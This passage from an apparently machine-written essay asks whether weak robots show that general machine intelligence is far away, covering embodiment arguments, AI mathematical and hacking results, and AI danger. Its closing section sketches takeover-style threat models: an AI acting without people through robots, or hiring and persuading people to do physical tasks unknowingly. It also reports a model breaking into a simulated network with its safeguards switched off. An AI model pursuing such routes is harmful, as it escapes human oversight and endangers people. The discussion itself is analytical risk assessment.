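This calculation somewhat understates a robot's chances, because robots can often try again. If a robot notices every failure and gets one more try at each failed step, a 95% success rate per step becomes 99.75%, and its chance of finishing all 20 steps rises to about 95%. Retrying works well with a towel, but not with a glass the robot has broken.

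It also takes a lot of testing to know whether a robot is reliable. A robot that fails one time in ten would still succeed 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so 30 straight successes aren't enough to tell a good robot from an excellent one. To be reasonably confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, we would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Few published robot tests come close to that, which is why DYNA's 200,000 towels are better evidence of reliability than a far more impressive video.

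Robots are highly reliable when people can arrange the work around them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots picking and moving goods in warehouses succeed over 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, which handles everything from books to bags of sweets, works at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and calls for human help when it can't handle an item. A company that uses Physical Intelligence's models also keeps what it calls a "remote intervention team". In a comment that Physical Intelligence published, the company says that better models have made the team's work less tiring.

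Getting a robot to this point still takes work for each job. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) explains that the company's partners record demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one partner had a robot smoothing the edges of small metal parts. Another fills dump trucks using a wheel loader with nobody inside. Yet *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still had no revenue in October 2026, when investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion. The company is young, so this isn't damning, but a robot that could reliably clear tables would easily find buyers.

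### A verdict on each problem

Locomotion is solved in the sense that robots can get around, but making a full-size humanoid safe near a child or a frail person is a separate, unsolved problem.

Manipulation is partly solved. Robots fold towels and pack goods commercially, and they can do many harder chores some of the time, but five-fingered robot hands still fail at most fine work.

Touch is open. Robots have turned out to need it less than most experts expected, but nothing yet comes close to a human fingertip.

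Physical common sense is partly solved. Robots now show some of it with objects they have little experience with, but none could yet be left unsupervised in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Premise 1, that robots fail at simple physical tasks, was fair in 2020 but is now true only if "fail" means "fail too often to be trusted at home". Premise 4, that no known method is close to supplying the missing understanding, is even harder to defend. Training large models on varied data has improved almost everything on the list except touch, and one general-purpose model doubled its predecessor's score in two months. Someone who still holds premise 4 has to explain why that progress should stop before robots become reliable.

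## Whether weak robots show that general intelligence is far away

Even if robots keep dropping soapy glasses for years, their failure would matter for general machine intelligence only if it comes from not understanding the physical world (premise 2) and general intelligence requires that understanding (premise 3). Brooks has been making the best-known case for premise 3 for more than 35 years.

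### Brooks's case for the body

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", that a system can be intelligent only if its internal representations connect to the physical world through sensors and motors rather than typed input. Most AI researchers at the time assumed that intelligence works on symbols, which Brooks called fundamentally flawed. Under that assumption, a vision program would describe a scene in terms such as "box", "bananas" and "above", and a separate program would reason about those terms without needing to know what they stood for.

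Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. One part of its program lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert also took cans that people put into its hand. Brooks's phrase for this approach was "the world is its own best model": Herbert didn't need a description of the office because it could keep checking the office itself.

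Brooks, like Moravec, argued from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reason are "rather simple" once a creature can sense and move well enough to survive. If he is right, engineers who can't build a robot that can work in a kitchen have not yet done the hard part, and a machine that writes good essays is weak evidence that they soon will.

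The dates support his argument less than they seem to. By his own figures, almost 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish, so most of that time went to things like photosynthesis rather than seeing and grasping. Evolution also had nothing to copy, whereas a language model is trained on much of what people have written. Brooks considered a related objection, that symbols were evolution's key invention and researchers could start from there. He answered that robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than his did. That was a fair answer about robots, but it doesn't settle what a machine can do if it doesn't have to move around in the physical world.

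Brooks has not given up the idea. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a recent post in which Brooks republished his 2011 paper on embodied intelligence. In a 2025 post, *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks also warns that when people see an AI system do one thing well, they immediately guess how good it must be at related things, and usually guess far too high. Such guesses work fairly well for people, since someone who talks fluently can usually reason too, but he says language models can only predict which words are likely to come next.

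### LeCun's teenager

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs, reaches a similar view by considering how fast people learn. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he concluded that language, unlike the real world, turned out to be easy for machines. He thinks predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the world is much harder to predict.

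AMI Labs is therefore building "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and predict what an action will do. LeCun says language models can't do this reliably (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

The teenager has spent about sixteen years watching things move before the first driving lesson. LeCun could agree, since he argues that language models lack this earlier learning. On this view, they lack a kind of data and a way of learning from it. A machine might get both from video without having a body, so LeCun's argument supports premise 3 but not Brooks's stronger claim.

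### Other reasons for robots to fail

Weak robots are evidence that general machine intelligence is far away only to the extent that we would expect better robots if it were near. Say somebody starts at even odds, and thinks weak robots are 95% likely if it is far away and 30% likely if it is near. Seeing weak robots should then raise their confidence that it is far away to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. But if poor hands and missing data would keep robots weak in either case, the 30% is too low. At 80%, the same observation takes them only to 54%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

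Brooks offers the lack of touch data as a reason to doubt humanoid robots. It is also a good reason to raise that second number, because it would hold the robots back however much their controllers understood. So would the limits of the industrial arms on which experienced human operators folded T-shirts no better than the robot did.

None of this shows that premise 2 is false. Some robots surely do fail because they can't predict what will happen to the mug on the magazine, but we can't tell how often that is the reason just by watching them fail. In 2020 a robot's behaviour was a reasonable proxy for what machines understood about the world. Now we can describe the mug and the magazine to a language model, or show it a picture, and ask it what will happen.

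### Reasoning without skilled hands

Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, never crawl or walk, yet they generally develop normal intelligence. General intelligence therefore can't require skilled movement. Stephen Hawking is weaker evidence for this. He did much of his best-known physics after motor neurone disease had taken away the use of his hands, but he had grown up with a working body, so his case shows only that an adult can keep reasoning without one.

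Defenders of embodiment can reasonably reply that these children see, hear and feel, can usually move a little, and affect the world by getting other people to do things. They also inherit a brain that evolved to control a body. Their cases therefore leave open whether a thinker needs some contact with the physical world, but they do refute the claim that a thinker needs dexterity, which is the claim that would make clumsy robots a bad sign.

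### What machines without bodies did in autumn 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper.

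The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independently written programs checked the logic.

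Alpöge guided Claude's search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts this months-long work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Expert guidance therefore can't explain most of the OpenAI results.

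The second result is about computer security. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards.

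The same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed in more than half of its attempts at simple tasks with robot arms, so someone who had seen only the robot test would have badly underestimated it.

So Brooks's warning needs a counterpart, because people can also infer too much from one failure. He made nearly this point himself in 1990, when audiences kept telling him that his robots couldn't do one thing or another. Nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains, he replied, and it is unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. It seems equally unfair to dismiss a theorem-prover because it can't clear a table. (Brooks did think that his own approach would eventually have to do everything. He was asking for time, which a defender of language models can ask for too.)

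### The embodiment side's reply

A defender of Brooks can say that language models get their grounding secondhand, from text shaped by its writers' bodily experience of heavy, wet and fragile things. That is probably true, but if a machine can get enough understanding from text to do the work, it doesn't need a body of its own. Premise 3 then gives us no reason to look at robots to judge how far away general intelligence is.

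Another reply is that people do much of their thinking with their bodies. Robohub's *Why intelligence requires both body and brain* describes research on Tetris, in which experienced players turn a falling shape on the screen to see where it fits, rather than only imagining it turned, and solve the problem faster that way. This is good evidence about people, but the players benefit from acting and seeing the result, and software can do that too. For example, a model attacking a network can try something, read the response and then try something else.

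The strongest reply is that mathematics and hacking are special cases. Neither result shows that a machine can do the full range of intellectual work, and Brooks would no doubt call them performance rather than competence. He explains why people confuse the two by comparing a language model to a fast talker who convinces people that there is more to it than there is. That explanation fits these results badly, because fluent talk doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof.

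### Checkable work and open-ended work

AI's successes may be special because they are easy to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on tasks where success is easy to verify and what it does on open-ended ones. It is easy to check whether a proof is valid or an attacker got into a network, but much harder to judge whether a research paper was worth writing. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, and will need to do so often because models are improving quickly.

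On this view, a task is easier for machines when the result is easy to check, whether or not it involves handling objects. The agents failed to write good research papers, though that requires no physical skill. Robots now fold towels commercially, and anyone can see whether a towel is folded.

Clearing a table is a problem for this view, because success is easy to see there too and robots still can't do it dependably. I suspect attempts must also be easy to repeat and check many times. A program can try a proof step a million times overnight, but a robot that tried to pick up a glass a million times would break many glasses, and simulators are worse at modeling slippery fingers than walking. Physical work therefore has its own difficulty, but the difficulty is getting enough practice, not the lack of understanding that premise 2 requires.

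LeCun agrees that mathematics and software are exceptions, but he proposes a different remedy. In his view, models will get better at open-ended work once they learn how the world behaves. Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that the same models could become excellent at predicting physical events, such as where a mug will fall, and still write papers that reviewers reject.

### The definition decides a lot

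*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about both the "intelligence" and the "generality" in AGI. The dispute that matters for this argument is whether general intelligence includes the ability to do physical tasks.

If general intelligence is defined to include physical tasks, weak robots do show that it is far away, but the forecast is then only about robotics. Under that definition, a machine could do all the world's legal, scientific and office work and still not count as generally intelligent because it couldn't wash dishes.

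If the term covers only intellectual tasks, weak robots are evidence only if premise 3 is true. Premise 3 is doubtful, because machines have done some of the hardest intellectual work without being able to wash dishes. Machines' weakness at open-ended work is the better reason to think that general machine intelligence is still some way off, and we can measure that weakness without building a robot.

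A poor understanding of the physical world would hurt performance on some intellectual tasks, such as giving advice about a burst pipe by telephone. But it makes more sense to test this by asking a model for that advice than by looking at how well a robot holds a spanner.

### What this means for AI danger

Some dangers do depend on capable robots. An AI system that tried to do without people would need robots to repair power lines, run mines and replace broken computers. Robot armies and the sudden loss of most manual jobs would also require capable robots. As long as robots stay weak, there is less reason to worry about these dangers.

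Weak robots are no reassurance about harm done through computers, since an attack on a hospital's computers could hurt patients without involving a robot. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections for that reason.

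Lacking a body is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a system without one could still act through people. Persuasion needs only words, as telephone fraud shows, and a system with access to money could pay people to do physical tasks. A courier will deliver a parcel, and a laboratory will run a test, without necessarily knowing who the customer is. Hiring people is slower and riskier than using robots for whoever does it, because people ask questions and sometimes call the police.

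LeCun is much less worried. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called AI taking over the world science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He expects progress to be gradual, and says that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The break-ins don't refute that last claim, because the institute had turned the safeguards off. But a system could do serious damage with far less intelligence than it would need to control humanity.

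Any reassurance from the weakness of today's robots may also not last, because AI that speeds up research could speed up robotics. Suppose a much better robot hand would take ten years to develop, four for design and programming and six for building and testing. AI that made the design and programming ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years. To save much more time, it would have to reduce the physical testing too, for instance by writing simulators good enough to replace most of it.

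Brooks gives reasons to expect the physical part to stay slow. Engineers could halve the current in digital circuits about 22 times, a factor of 4 million, and the circuits still worked. A machine that lifts objects might shrink by a factor of four at best, so he doesn't expect robots to get cheap the way computers did. He first rode in a self-driving car on a freeway in 2012, and thirteen years later he could take one in only a handful of American cities. These are better reasons to expect slow deployment than slow invention, and a dangerous use of robots might not need millions of them.

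Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, though their rejected papers suggest that agents couldn't yet do the open-ended part of that research. Much of robotics may be easier to automate, because it is often easy to see whether a robot has succeeded. AI agents could propose a new training method, try it in simulation and keep whatever works. People would be needed mainly to run the real robots and clean up what they break.
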